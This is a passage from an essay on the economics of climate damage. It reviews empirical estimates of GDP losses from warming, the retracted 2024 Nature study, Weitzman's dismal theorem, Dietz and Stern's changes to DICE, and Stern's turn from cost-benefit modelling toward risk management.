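Warming could damage social, organisational or environmental capital, meaning the networks, institutions and ecosystems on which production depends. Conflict or mass migration can break these up. A modeller would add these forms of capital to the production function alongside K, N and L.

Storms and rising seas could destroy physical capital and land. In the model, the capital that carries over to the next year would become (1 − m(T))K, where m(T) is the share lost to climate change. If people abandon a town, they also lose the use of any buildings still standing.

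Productivity could fall even where the capital survives. Dams and irrigation canals designed for particular rivers may be much less useful if the flow changes. Output would then depend on past as well as current temperatures.

Finally, people could learn less. Farmers and fishers know how to work in the climate they grew up in, and some of that knowledge loses its value when conditions change. Firms learn by investing in new things, so they learn less if most of their investment goes on repairs.

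Of the four, damage to learning most directly causes permanently slower growth. Damage to physical capital mainly lowers the level of output. In a standard growth model, capital might earn 30 percent of income and require yearly investment of 7 percent of the capital stock to cover wear and growth. If storms destroy another 1 percent of the stock every year, output ends up about 6 percent lower but then grows as fast as before. Productivity losses likewise slow growth only while new losses keep occurring.

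Pindyck adds that money spent on sea walls and air conditioning is not available for research or factories. *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026), a fact sheet for journalists from Science Media Center Germany, separates costs that last as long as the warmer climate, such as cooling, from one-off costs, such as moving a business away from the coast. Faster warming raises the one-off costs because more infrastructure needs replacing early. The fact sheet also lists benefits of warming, including lower heating bills, fewer deaths from cold and better yields for some crops.

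### Placeholders and non-market harm

Nordhaus agreed, in a message that Stern published with his permission, that there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate damages reliably above 3°C. He called damage estimates at such temperatures "placeholders subject to further research" and said that modellers should test how much their results depend on them.

Using placeholder damage estimates for high temperatures is a reasonable way to fill a gap in a calculation, but it is harder to defend as a basis for the advice drawn from DICE. Stern and colleagues point out that the model's optimal path, as Nordhaus reported it in 2018, passes 3°C by 2100, so the optimum itself depends on placeholders. Warming in this range is a real possibility, since current policies leave about a one-in-three chance of exceeding 2.8°C this century. Stern has no damage figure for 4 or 5°C either, but he claims only that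 nobody can be confident the damage would be small, which requires much less evidence.

Stern wrote in *Nature* in 2016 that the models should count loss of life and well-being as well as output. The Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group critical of climate regulation, accused him of misdescribing the models, which it said already do this. FUND includes deaths from heat, malaria and diarrhoea as well as the loss of species and wetlands, and Hope designed PAGE to cover threatened ecosystems and extreme weather.

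The institute is right about what the models contain, and the Review's main case also included non-market harm. But a model can include a harm and still give it very little weight. For a person on the average 1990 income in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, FUND values the loss of species at no more than $50 a year, well under 1 percent of that income.

In 2013 Stern also objected to putting a price on lives and adding the result to income. He preferred to report deaths separately so that a total would not hide them. During the Great Leap Forward and the accompanying famine, for example, China's recorded GDP fell by 4 to 5 percent a year, while 20 to 30 million people or more died.

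### Does warming lower output or slow its growth?

Economists have since tried to measure damage directly from data on weather and output, and they still disagree widely. In *Die Kosten des Klimawandels*, an August press briefing, Auffhammer, Schwarze and Seneviratne (2026) discussed two estimates of the loss from 3°C of warming, one of about 3 percent of world output and the other of half.

Much of the earlier disagreement was about whether warming lowers the level of output or its growth. With T as the temperature and b and c as the strength of the effect, the two possibilities are:

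Level effect: growth in year t = g − b(T_t − T_(t−1))

Growth effect: growth in year t = g − cT_t

Suppose a country normally grows at 2 percent a year, but grows at only 1 percent in a year that is 1°C hotter than normal. When the temperature returns to normal, the economy grows at about 3 percent for a year and recovers the loss if heat affects the level of output, but it returns to 2 percent growth and never recovers the loss if heat affects growth. Now suppose the extra degree is permanent. The level effect lowers output by 1 percent, while the growth effect lowers growth by one percentage point every year, so that after a century an economy that started at 100 reaches 270 instead of 724.

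So the same bad year can imply a loss of 1 percent or 63 percent, depending on whether the economy recovers afterward. It is hard to tell from the data whether it has, because growth goes up and down for many other reasons and a recovery may take several years.

Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 136 countries over about 50 years and found in 2012 that higher temperatures reduced growth, mainly in poor countries. In 2015 Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel found that warming helps cold countries and harms hot ones. Assuming that these effects on growth are permanent, they projected that unchecked warming would reduce world GDP by 20 to 30 percent by 2099, though they cautioned that it is difficult to tell whether warming affects the level of GDP or its growth rate. In 2021 Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton tested many versions of the equation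 relating temperature to GDP by how well each predicted data they had held back. In their preferred version, warming affects the level of GDP, and the loss is 1 to 3 percent.

*Persistent Effect of Temperature on GDP identified from Lower Frequency Temperature Variability* (Bastien-Olvera, Granella and Moore, 2022) examines slower swings in temperature instead of single years. If temperature affected only the level of output, its link with growth should fade over longer periods as economies recover. The paper found that the link persisted in three sets of GDP data.

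In *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?*, Nath, Ramey and Klenow (2025) argue for a position in between. In their model, each country builds partly on its own technology and partly on that of the leading countries, which has weight ω. If heat makes a country 1 percent worse at adopting technology every year, it falls behind until the gap reaches about 1/ω percent, or about 10 percent if ω is 0.1. The country falls behind forever only if ω is zero, which seems unlikely because income differences between countries tend to last while growth differences tend to fade.

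Nath and colleagues then used data from 1960 to 2019 to trace the effects of unexpectedly hot years. In a country with an average temperature of 25°C, an extra degree lowers GDP by about 1 percent that year, and five years later GDP is still down by slightly more than that. This is partly because about 40 percent of the extra warmth remains after one year and 20 percent after five. The researchers allowed for this by dividing the total response of income over ten years by the total response of temperature.

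Nath and colleagues project that 3.7°C of warming would reduce world GDP by 8 to 13 percent in 2099. Sub-Saharan Africa would lose 21 percent, compared with 5 percent under a pure level effect and 88 percent under a permanent growth effect. Europe would gain slightly, whereas a permanent growth effect would nearly double its income. Those extremes are a good reason to doubt that country growth rates diverge forever. This argument is less helpful if warming also slows innovation in the leading countries, because other countries then have no unaffected leader to catch up with. Nath and colleagues allow for such a slowdown, which adds almost 1 percentage point to the loss, but they have no direct evidence of its size. They also leave out coastal flooding, tipping points and migration.

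Matthias Kalkuhl and Leonie Wenz used data on regions within countries to estimate a loss of 7 to 14 percent for 3.5°C of warming, according to a summary by the research library Altiorem.

### The retracted *Nature* study

Wenz also co-wrote the most widely publicised estimate, published in *Nature* in April 2024. She, Maximilian Kotz and Anders Levermann, all of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), used four decades of data from some 1,600 regions to estimate how long the effects of weather on growth last. They projected that climate change would reduce world income by 19 percent by mid-century and 62 percent by 2100. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and regulators, based new damage estimates on the study, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

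In August 2025 other researchers, including Hsiang, showed that the result depended heavily on faulty data from Uzbekistan. The data for 1995–1999 used the wrong exchange rate, which created a false jump in output in 2000. Without Uzbekistan, which has less than half a percent of the world's people, the estimated loss in 2100 fell from 62 to 23 percent (Woodward and Ballard, 2025, *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted*). Christof Schötz, who also works at PIK, separately pointed out that neighbouring regions share weather and recessions, so 1,600 regions provide far less independent evidence than was assumed in the study.

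The authors corrected the data, added controls and allowed for links between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. The mid-century estimate fell only from 19 to 17 percent, but its likely range widened from 11–29 to 6–31 percent, according to PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025). The changes were too large for a correction, so the authors retracted the paper in December 2025 and said they would submit a new version. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still ignored strong links between regions that are farther apart but have closely connected economies. The central estimate may still hold, but the authors changed the data and the controls together, so it is hard to judge how robust the first result was.

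In *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, posted in November 2026, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner used data from 1,659 regions and allowed some seasons to warm faster than others. This adds 0.052 percentage points to the estimated loss of annual growth in mid-century, or about 16 percent of the damage found by the usual method. The total loss would then be nearly 0.4 points a year. If a loss of that size lasted a century, an economy that otherwise grows at 2 percent would end up about 31 percent smaller, but economists still disagree about whether such losses last.

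### Global instead of local temperature

The highest of the recent estimates comes from *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) and does not depend on a permanent growth effect. The paper examines how world output changes when the whole planet is unusually warm. Most earlier studies compare countries and include a control for each year, which removes anything that affects all countries at once. If warm oceans bring droughts and storms to many countries in the same year, that control removes most of the damage from the estimate.

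Using data for 173 countries since 1960, Bilal and Känzig estimate that a temporary 1°C shock to global temperature lowers world GDP per head by up to 14 percent after six years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 22 percent. In data for 43 countries going back to 1860, the peak loss is 18 percent. Only about half of the extra warmth remains in the following years, so they estimate a larger loss, 22 to 34 percent, from a permanent 1°C rise. When they applied the same method to each country's own temperature, the estimated loss from a permanent rise was only about 3 percent.

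They then used a growth model to project the effect of warming reaching 3°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100, or 2°C above 2024. GDP per head ends up 53 percent lower than it would without that warming, with a range of 29 to 77 percent. Growth in the model is exogenous, and warming lowers only the level of productivity. They conclude that earlier models found small losses because economists had calibrated them to local temperatures, not because, as Stern says, the economics was incomplete. On this view, the weak damage function is the main fault in Stern's equation, and f(t) can stay. If growth would otherwise be 2 percent a year, people in 2100 would still be about twice as rich as in 2024.

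The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in 2026, but there are good reasons for caution. The headline loss was 12 percent per degree in Bilal and Känzig's November 2024 version and is now over 20 percent. Much of the increase seems to come from describing a permanent rise in temperature instead of a temporary shock. The estimate also relies on a single global temperature record, and Bilal and Känzig scale up from swings of a few tenths of a degree. According to Pielke's *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, a 2026 replication of this paper and two others, including the one by Burke and colleagues, found that a few outlying observations drove the results. Bilal and Känzig had reported that no particular years drove theirs.

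The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with what people have experienced so far. Bilal and Känzig calculate that world GDP per head would be more than 20 percent higher today without the warming since 1960, and they attribute about half of the effect of global temperature to extreme weather. That implies extreme weather now costs very roughly 10 percent of world GDP, about fifty times the roughly $200 billion in direct losses in 2025. Direct losses leave out lost work and investments that never happened, but those would have to be enormous to explain the difference.

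The main estimates compare as follows. The 2023 figures for DICE, by Lint Barrage and Nordhaus, are as Nath and colleagues report them.

| Estimate | Warming | Loss of world GDP | Type of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, 2018 | 3°C | 2.1% | Level |
| DICE, 2023 | 3°C | 1.6%, or 3.1% with tipping points and non-market harm | Level |
| Newell and colleagues | Several degrees | 1–3% | Level |
| Kalkuhl and Wenz | 3.5°C | 7–14% | Level |
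| Nath and colleagues | 3.7°C | 8–13% | Slower growth for a decade or more |
| Burke and colleagues | Unchecked, to 2099 | 20–30% | Permanently slower growth |
| Bilal and Känzig | 3°C | 53% | Level |

The estimates of around 10 percent look the most credible, because they don't require country growth rates to diverge forever or extreme weather to have already cost the world a tenth of its output. They are several times DICE's losses, even allowing for the extra half degree or so of warming. This supports Stern's complaint about weak damage functions more than his complaint about exogenous growth. But all these studies rely on small changes in temperature, in a world that has warmed by little more than 1°C. Their figures for 4 or 5°C would be extrapolations, like Nordhaus's, and would miss any wars or mass migrations that begin only at those temperatures.

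## How catastrophe was left out of the models, and what adding it does

Stern uses "catastrophe" to mean that hundreds of millions of people can no longer live where they do now. Drought, flooding, heat or the sea would ruin the farming and water supplies they depend on and force them to move, which would lead to long and widespread wars. GDP would fall too, but he considers it a poor guide to this kind of loss. Historians of the Maya, for example, write mainly about the disappearance of the people, who numbered between 3 and 14 million in the eighth and ninth centuries and around 30,000 by the sixteenth.

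Stern thinks warming of 4°C could be catastrophic because it is so far outside human experience. Average temperatures have stayed within about 1.5°C of their mean for the past seven or eight thousand years, while people took up settled farming and built towns. The planet has probably not been regularly 4°C warmer than before industrialisation for at least 10 million years. Stern cites an estimate that a 2-metre rise in sea level might displace up to 200 million people. He notes that a treaty could not halt a changing climate the way peace treaties settled some past wars.

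Stern accepts that modern societies may cope better than the Maya did, but he says no one can be confident that very few people would move. He doesn't forecast how many would.

### Processes missing from the models

Economists take their temperature projections from climate science, and Stern thinks the climate models were also too narrow. In 2013 he wrote that they generally omitted methane from thawing permafrost and the sea bed, the collapse of polar ice sheets on land, and the complex interactions between climate and ecosystems. He thought they might understate the risks from other processes that they did include: ocean acidification, the collapse of the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north, the dying back of the Amazon and other tropical forests, and the chaotic behaviour of complex systems in general.

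Many of these involve tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change becomes abrupt or hard to reverse. Some would also release greenhouse gases, causing further warming. The climate scientist Brian Hoskins described the models' output as "the climate we get if we are very lucky".

The distant past gives some reason to think climate models are too stable. The Sahara was green between 9,000 and 5,000 years ago and then quickly became desert, but the models generally fail to reproduce this change. They can simulate the collapses of the Atlantic circulation during the last ice age only if the modeller applies a very large disturbance. This evidence is suggestive at best, because scientists often have to use simplified models to simulate such long periods.

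Stern says those who modelled the impacts on people concentrated on the effects they could calculate, which were often not the ones that matter most for people's lives. Droughts and floods are local, and simulating them requires more detail than the data and computers can supply. The models usually left out mass migration altogether.

Stern doesn't blame modellers for leaving out what they cannot represent, but he insists that "omissions from a model should not imply omissions from the argument". If a modeller leaves out the ice sheets because nobody knows how fast they would collapse, the calculation counts the damage from their collapse as zero. Nobody believes that figure, but the total given to a finance minister includes it. An economist who follows Stern's principle would describe the missing risk alongside the total and ask whether it could change the decision.

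The principle doesn't determine how much weight an omitted risk deserves, and evidence since 2013 has made some of these risks look smaller and others larger. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment estimated that thawing permafrost would release about 18 billion tonnes of carbon as carbon dioxide by 2100 for each degree of warming, less than two years of current human emissions. It considered a significant release of sea-bed methane this century very unlikely. The ice sheets look more worrying than they did. In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated in *Science* that the Greenland and West Antarctic sheets could pass their tipping points at around 1.5°C, although the melting would then take centuries or longer.

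### The 2016 article in *Nature*

Stern repeated this criticism for a wider scientific audience in February 2016, in *Current climate models are grossly misleading* (Stern, 2016). He asked researchers to produce better estimates in time for the next IPCC report. A press release from his university, LSE (2016), lists thawing permafrost, methane release, rising seas, extreme weather and conflict as his examples of what IAMs fail to capture. He called these hard-to-predict effects "the most troubling potential consequences of inaction".

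Stern could cite the IPCC in support. In its Fifth Assessment, the IPCC estimated that roughly 2°C of further warming would cause losses equal to 0.2 to 2 percent of income. It called these estimates incomplete, said losses were more likely to be above the range than below it, and noted that few studies had looked beyond 3°C. Many of the estimates left out tipping points.

Stern also objected to the way modellers measure the cost of cutting emissions. They compare a path with climate policy to a baseline in which fossil fuel use keeps rising without harming growth. If output on the policy path ends up 2 percent below that baseline, the policy seems to cost 2 percent. But if unchecked warming would have taken 10 percent off the baseline, people are better off with the policy, and the comparison doesn't show this.

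Stern wanted more realistic damage functions and also other kinds of models, because "incremental improvements" to IAMs might not be enough. One kind adds random shocks to a model of the whole economy. Another, the agent-based model, simulates many separate firms and households that react to one another, so a local disaster can spread through bankruptcies and lost orders. In 2018, Francesco Lamperti and colleagues published an agent-based climate model that produced much larger losses than standard IAMs. The IPCC's next report, in 2022, gave no robust range for global losses because the estimates varied too widely and their methods were too different to compare.

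### The dismal theorem

Weitzman made a different argument about catastrophe, which people often confuse with Stern's. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009), he argued that under certain assumptions the expected loss from climate change is infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

The argument begins with climate sensitivity. Pindyck sets out a simple formula for it from the climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker:

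S = λ₀ / (1 − f)

λ₀ is the warming from doubled carbon dioxide if nothing else in the climate responds, about 1.2°C, and f is the combined strength of the feedbacks, such as extra water vapour in warmer air. If f is 0.6, S is 3°C. If f is really 0.4, S falls to 2°C, but if f is 0.8, S rises to 6°C. Errors of the same size in f therefore raise S by much more than they lower it, and the distribution of S has a long upper tail.

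Scientists don't know the exact shape of that distribution either, and have to estimate its spread from limited evidence. Even if it is a bell curve, it could be a very wide one. Averaging over all the possible bell curves gives a distribution with a fat tail, in which probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

The last step is to include the value of consumption. With η at 2, an extra pound is worth four times as much each time consumption halves. The possible disasters can be arranged in a series, each leaving people with half as much as the one before. The expected value of an extra pound is the sum of its value in each disaster multiplied by that disaster's probability. In a thin-tailed distribution, each disaster is eventually less than a quarter as likely as the one before, so the falling probability outweighs the rising value and the sum is finite. In a fat-tailed distribution,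 the probability might fall in proportion to 1/n³, where n is the number of halvings. The tenth disaster is then only 27 percent less likely than the ninth, but a pound is worth four times as much in it, so it adds nearly three times as much to the sum. The eleventh adds even more, and the sum grows without limit. People today should then be willing to give up almost anything to ensure that the future has one more pound.

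Weitzman (2011) describes this as a race between falling probabilities and rising damages. Under his assumptions, damages win.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters greatly, but said that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra pound rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people should pay almost any price to reduce even a minute chance of extinction from any cause, including asteroids, and no society behaves like that. Stern and colleagues report that economists on Nordhaus's side argued that the problem disappears if the risk grows slowly enough and the discount rate is high enough, while Weitzman maintained that no plausible amount of discounting would remove it.

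Pindyck also rejects the second condition. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, he notes that the theorem implies people should sacrifice close to 100 percent of GDP to cut emissions. That conclusion disappears if the modeller caps the value of an extra pound, but the answer then depends on the cap, and there is no obvious way to choose one.

According to a paper summarised in Stand-Up Economist's *Climate change fat tails my paper with Gerard Roe*, the ocean can absorb an enormous amount of heat, and the climate takes a long time to respond fully if its sensitivity is high. The hottest futures are therefore also the most distant, which gives people more time to respond and makes the result depend more on δ.

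Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested Weitzman's dismal theorem against estimates of the social cost of carbon. Two of the three models they examined did not support it, and the third supported it only at low discount rates, but a meta-analysis of published estimates could not reject it. More data may never settle whether the theorem holds, because it depends on the shape of the tail beyond anything scientists have observed. Under the IPCC's newer range for climate sensitivity, extreme values are less likely but still possible.

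Weitzman's theorem shows that an expected loss can depend almost entirely on outcomes about which there is no evidence. It gives no good reason to think that the loss is actually infinite. Weitzman wrote in 2011 that he was "far more committed" to the basic ideas behind his approach than to the particular form he had given them.

### Danger in the middle of the distribution

Stern values Weitzman's work but thinks that talk of tails makes the danger sound remote. When he wrote in 2013, 4°C of warming was close to the middle of some projections for unchecked emissions. He expected "immense problems" at that temperature and added that "the tail is even worse".

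Stern's argument works even when expected losses are finite. A 40 percent chance of losing half of consumption means an average loss of 20 percent, while a 1 percent chance of losing nine-tenths means an average loss of 0.9 percent. Even with η at 2, which gives the worst outcomes much more weight, the more likely disaster lowers expected utility more than four times as much. A modeller who adds a fat tail of temperatures but keeps a mild damage function therefore addresses Weitzman's criticism but not Stern's.

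The central projection for warming this century has since moved to just under 3°C. Warming of 4°C is now unlikely, though still far more likely than the disasters in Weitzman's theorem, so Stern's point depends mostly on what happens at around 3°C. He wrote in 2013 that many of the effects he feared at 4°C might already be strong at 3°C. But the most credible estimates of the economic loss at about 3°C are closer to a tenth of output than to half.

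### Dietz and Stern's changes to DICE

In *Endogenous growth, convexity of damage and climate risk* (Dietz and Stern, 2015), Stern and Simon Dietz tested the effect of adding catastrophe to a standard model, Nordhaus's DICE. They changed growth, damages and climate sensitivity and kept the rest, including Nordhaus's discounting parameters (δ of 1.5 percent and η of 1.5). Nordhaus had attributed the Review's conclusions largely to its low discount rate, but a low discount rate could not explain the new results because they used his parameters.

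Dietz and Stern built two versions of the model in which climate damage has lasting effects. In one, 30 percent of the damage falls on the capital stock. Because firms learn by investing, the economy loses knowledge along with the buildings and machines. In the other, 5 percent of the damage falls on productivity. That share is much smaller, but productivity in the model wears out at only 1 percent a year, compared with 10 percent for capital, so the effects last much longer. They had very little evidence for either share.

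For damages, they added a term suggested by Weitzman to the DICE formula:

D = 1 − 1 / (1 + π₂T² + π₃T^6.754)

The new term is tiny at low temperatures and grows very fast at high ones. Its size depends on π₃, which they set so that half of output is lost either at 6°C, as Weitzman proposed, or at 4°C. The formula gives these losses, as a percentage of output:

| Warming | Standard DICE | Half lost at 6°C | Half lost at 4°C |
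|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 3°C | 2.5 | 3.3 | 14 |
| 4°C | 4.3 | 9.5 | 50 |
| 6°C | 9.3 | 50 | 94 |

Finally, they replaced the single climate sensitivity of 3°C with a fat-tailed distribution based on the IPCC's 2013 report. The distribution has a mean of 2.9°C and gives a 5 percent chance that the sensitivity exceeds 5.3°C.

If nobody cuts emissions, people in the standard DICE model are more than 15 times as rich in 2205 as in 2005. Adding lasting damage to productivity reduces this to 11.4 times. If 4°C of warming is also assumed to destroy half of output, consumption per head peaks before 2100 and then falls to around today's level or lower. All three results use a climate sensitivity of 3°C, so the collapse does not depend on an unusually sensitive climate.

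Dietz and Stern then calculated the optimal carbon price. Standard DICE gives about $14 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2015. With uncertain climate sensitivity, the other versions give roughly these prices in 2012 dollars:

| Lasting damage to | DICE damage function | Half lost at 6°C | Half lost at 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | $22 | $32 | $72 |
| Productivity | $34 | $46 | $103 |

Their headline carbon price range of $32–103 covers the versions with the steeper damage functions. The price rises to $82–260 within two decades. Expected warming peaks at about 1.5 to 2°C, compared with 3.5°C in standard DICE.

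Lasting damage alone raises the price from $14 to $22 or $34. Switching from the DICE damage function to the steepest one then roughly triples it. Evidence from weather and output data also suggests that weak damage functions are the larger fault.

The effect of uncertainty about climate sensitivity depends on the damage function. In the capital version with the DICE damage function, replacing the single value with the distribution lowers the optimal carbon price by about 8 percent, because most of the distribution lies below 3°C and the high temperatures in the tail cause little damage. In the productivity version with the steepest damages, the same change raises the price by 41 percent. A fat tail matters in this model only if very high temperatures are also very destructive, so Weitzman's concern about the tail depends partly on Stern's concern about damages.

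Dietz and Stern defend the assumption that 4°C destroys half of output as no less plausible than the standard loss of 4 percent. They may be right, but mainly because the standard figure is itself weak. At 3.7°C their two curves give losses of about 7 and 38 percent, before counting the lasting effects. Nath, Ramey and Klenow estimate a loss of 8 to 13 percent at that temperature, much closer to the gentler curve. That makes a carbon price of $32 to $46 easier to defend than one of $72 to $103. Dietz and Stern also advise caution about the top of their range, because in DICE economies can replace their power stations and factories quickly at no extra cost.

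### Other attempts to add the missing risks

Also in 2015, Frances Moore and Delavane Diaz of Stanford University used data where Dietz and Stern had used assumptions. They put published estimates of how temperature affects economic growth into a version of DICE with rich and poor regions. Warming slowed growth sharply in the poor regions and much less in the rich ones. The best policy in their model was to eliminate emissions soon and keep warming below 2°C. Their social cost of carbon was $220 a tonne, about six times the earlier figure, according to Truthdig's *Higher Social Costs Bolster Case for Emissions Curbs*. Skeptical Science gives their range as about $70 to $400.

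Diaz told Stanford News (2015) that such rapid cuts "may not necessarily be economically optimal", because the model leaves out the time that clean technologies take to develop and any effect of the cuts on growth. She and Moore found that the best policy is much less strict if countries become less sensitive to heat as they get richer. Their estimate also depends on permanent effects of warming on growth, which later evidence makes unlikely.

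In 2020 Martin Hänsel and colleagues updated DICE with newer climate science, larger damages and a wide range of expert recommendations for δ and η. Stern and colleagues report that the optimal path then agreed with the Paris Agreement's goal of holding warming well below 2°C. That year another group added the large growth effects found by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel to DICE and also got an optimum of about 2°C. Hänsel's result is harder to interpret than Dietz and Stern's because many of the experts preferred a lower discount rate than Nordhaus did, so some of the change comes from ethics rather than better estimates of damage.

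In 2021, Simon Dietz, James Rising, Thomas Stoerk and Gernot Wagner combined existing studies of eight tipping points in one model. These included permafrost, sea-bed methane, the ice sheets, the Amazon, the Atlantic circulation and the Indian monsoon. Together, the eight raised the SCC by about 25 percent, with roughly a one-in-ten chance of more than doubling it. The increase is modest for events that Stern regards as potentially catastrophic, and the largest contribution came from sea-bed methane, which the IPCC now considers very unlikely to matter this century.

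In the model, all eight tipping points together lower consumption by about 1 percent at 3°C of warming and 1.4 percent at 6°C. These losses are small partly because the underlying studies measured effects such as extra warming and flooded coasts and mostly left out wars and mass migration. Steve Keen, Timothy Lenton and others objected in 2022 that losses this small are inconsistent with the science of tipping points, and their criticism of the 6°C figure is convincing. A modeller who adds a tipping point to an IAM still has to decide what it would do to people, so adding one does not by itself add the catastrophe Stern describes.

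Nordhaus's estimates have also changed. In DICE-2023, which he built with Lint Barrage, warming on the optimal path stays below 3°C in 2100, whereas it exceeded 3°C in his 2018 version. The social cost of carbon is also much higher than before.

The broadest recent comparison is a 2024 study by Moore and colleagues, including Dietz, Rising and Wagner. They collected 1,823 estimates of the SCC from 147 studies and surveyed the researchers who had produced them. Lasting damages, the treatment of the climate system and the weight given to poor people's losses explained much of the variation. The researchers thought published estimates were generally too low because too few included such features. When Moore's team reweighted the estimates to match these judgements, the average for 2020 was $283 a tonne, with a 5–95 percent range of $32 to $874. The reweighting relies on the opinions of people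 who work in the field, so it isn't independent evidence about damages, but it does show that few of them would defend the low figures standard IAMs used to give.

### Whether to repair the models or replace them

Dietz and Stern subtitled their paper "how Nordhaus' framework supports deep cuts in carbon emissions". If they are right, cost-benefit analysis works and modellers had been using the wrong inputs. Economists can then treat the dispute over climate policy as a dispute about damages, which research can gradually narrow. Different teams have made very different changes to the models, and nearly all of these changes have raised the carbon price, which supports this case. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these teams set out to add harms that earlier modellers had missed. Fewer have looked as hard for missing kinds of adaptation, which Moore and Diaz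 found could greatly reduce the optimal cuts.

Pindyck thinks that repairs of this kind don't address the main problem. In his paper, he asks what we can learn from the models about climate policy and answers "Very little". A modeller who chooses Nordhaus's inputs gets an SCC of around $20 a tonne, while one who chooses the Review's gets more than $200, and nothing in the models shows which inputs are right. He worries most that the result looks like a measurement. The possibility of catastrophe strongly affects the SCC, but an IAM contains no information about it beyond what the modeller put in, so he calls the precision "illusory and misleading".

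He suggests a simpler approach, like the one analysts took to nuclear war during the Cold War. They had no data to estimate the chance of a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, so they considered what was plausible and used that to judge the benefits of arms control. For climate change, economists and climate scientists would agree on a plausible range of catastrophic losses and a rough probability for each, then work out how much it is worth paying to avoid them. If the benefits were large for any reasonable δ and η, they would justify strict limits on emissions.

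This would make the guesswork visible, but it would still be a cost-benefit calculation with guessed inputs. Running an IAM with several openly stated damage functions, as Dietz and Stern did, makes the guesswork visible in much the same way. Pindyck did not entirely reject the models' results. He was willing to start with a carbon tax at the US government's figure of $21 or $33 a tonne, which came from three IAMs.

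In the 2022 revision of their paper, Stern and colleagues accept that some of the more plausible inputs bring the models' recommendations close to the Paris targets. But they treat this as evidence against the models, because small changes in the inputs change the recommendations so much. A meta-analysis they cite found published values of the social cost of carbon ranging from −$13 to $2,387 a tonne. In another study, allowing for inequality within regions changed the best policy more than adding certain catastrophic damage at 4 or 6°C. Stern and colleagues conclude that integrated assessment models are so "unrobust" that they are unhelpful to policymakers. They think averaging many studies wouldn't solve the problem, because it would give bad studies as much weight as good ones.

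This is a strong objection to using an IAM to find the exact optimum, but a weaker one to using it to judge whether present policy is too lax. In 2015 most of the world's emissions carried no carbon price, while Dietz and Stern's prices run from $14 in standard DICE to $103 in their most pessimistic version. A government could see that the price should rise without knowing which figure was right, since even the price from Nordhaus's standard model was enough to show this. The range was much less useful for choosing between limits of 2°C and 3°C, the question on which Nordhaus and Stern disagreed.

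Stern grew more critical of the models over these years. In 2013 he called for "a new generation of models" in climate science, impacts and economics, and suggested ways to include lasting damage in the existing ones. He and Dietz tried some of these suggestions in 2015. In 2016 he doubted that gradual improvements would be enough. By 2022 he and his co-authors held that some of the faults "cannot be corrected with further research", even with more realistic damage functions. They still wanted economists to use a variety of models and acknowledged progress in modelling damages and inequality, but they had given up on finding the right climate target by maximising expected utility.

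Some of the faults they consider beyond repair look easier to fix than others. They say that expected utility may be undefined when the risks are extreme, but Pindyck's ceiling on the value of an extra pound would make it finite, though modellers would have to choose one more debatable number. They also say that if δ is zero, total well-being over an endless future may be infinite, which makes it impossible to rank policies. The Review had avoided this by setting δ at 0.1 percent to allow for the chance of extinction. Stern and colleagues reply that this chance depends partly on climate policy, so a modeller can't treat it as fixed. The calculation is still possible, but more complicated.

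They also point out that people's preferences change, partly in response to policy. For example, if people come to prefer eating less meat, an emissions cut that looks like a large sacrifice by today's tastes may barely reduce their well-being. A modeller can test different assumptions about future tastes, but has no neutral way to choose whose tastes should count.

The hardest fault to repair is deep uncertainty, the lack of agreed probabilities. In 2013 Stern set aside the difference between known and unknown probabilities in a footnote, but by 2022 it was central to his case. It matters because assuming that half of output is lost at 4°C of warming rather than 6°C more than doubles the carbon price in both versions of Dietz and Stern's model, and no modern economy has experienced either temperature.

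## Risk management as a rule for choosing climate policy

If economists cannot agree on the probability of disaster, a government needs a way to choose a climate target without it. Stern proposes excluding the most dangerous paths first and comparing only the rest. He had argued for something like this since 2008, but for years he presented it as ordinary economics.

### From ordinary economics to an alternative

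In his 2008 lecture, Stern said a government should first choose a limit on the stock of greenhouse gases by comparing the risks at each level with the cost of stopping there. It should then work out the yearly emissions that fit the limit, and set a carbon price last. Comparing risks was "the main plank of the argument", and models had a "valuable supplementary role". He likened climate models to the large models that economists use to estimate the effects of tariffs. The trade models have firmer foundations, yet most economists prefer to argue about trade from theory, history and studies of particular countries.

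Stern insisted that he was keeping to standard theory. He described cost-benefit analysis as a set of shortcuts for valuing small changes, which economists derived from a general theory of welfare. He argued that climate change is too large for these shortcuts, so economists must return to the general theory. "This is not at all to use a different theory," he said. On this view, someone with a good enough model could check a judgement about risks by calculating expected utility.

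In 2013 Stern used stronger wording, calling climate policy "a risk-management problem of immense proportions". He still wanted better models, and quoted the economist Frank Hahn's remark that a model is "just a sentence in an argument". But he now added that governments have to decide while economists are still improving the models, because carbon dioxide is very hard to take out of the air and power stations last for decades.

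Stern broke with standard theory in 2021 and 2022. He and the economist Joseph Stiglitz published *The Social Cost of Carbon, Risk, Distribution, Market Failures* in February 2021, then revised it with Charlotte Taylor a year later under a new title, mainly to strengthen the argument about method. In the revision, they write that under deep uncertainty the maximisation of expected utility "lacks credible foundations". This contradicts what Stern said in 2008 and makes his position harder to refute, because critics can no longer do so with a better calculation of expected utility.

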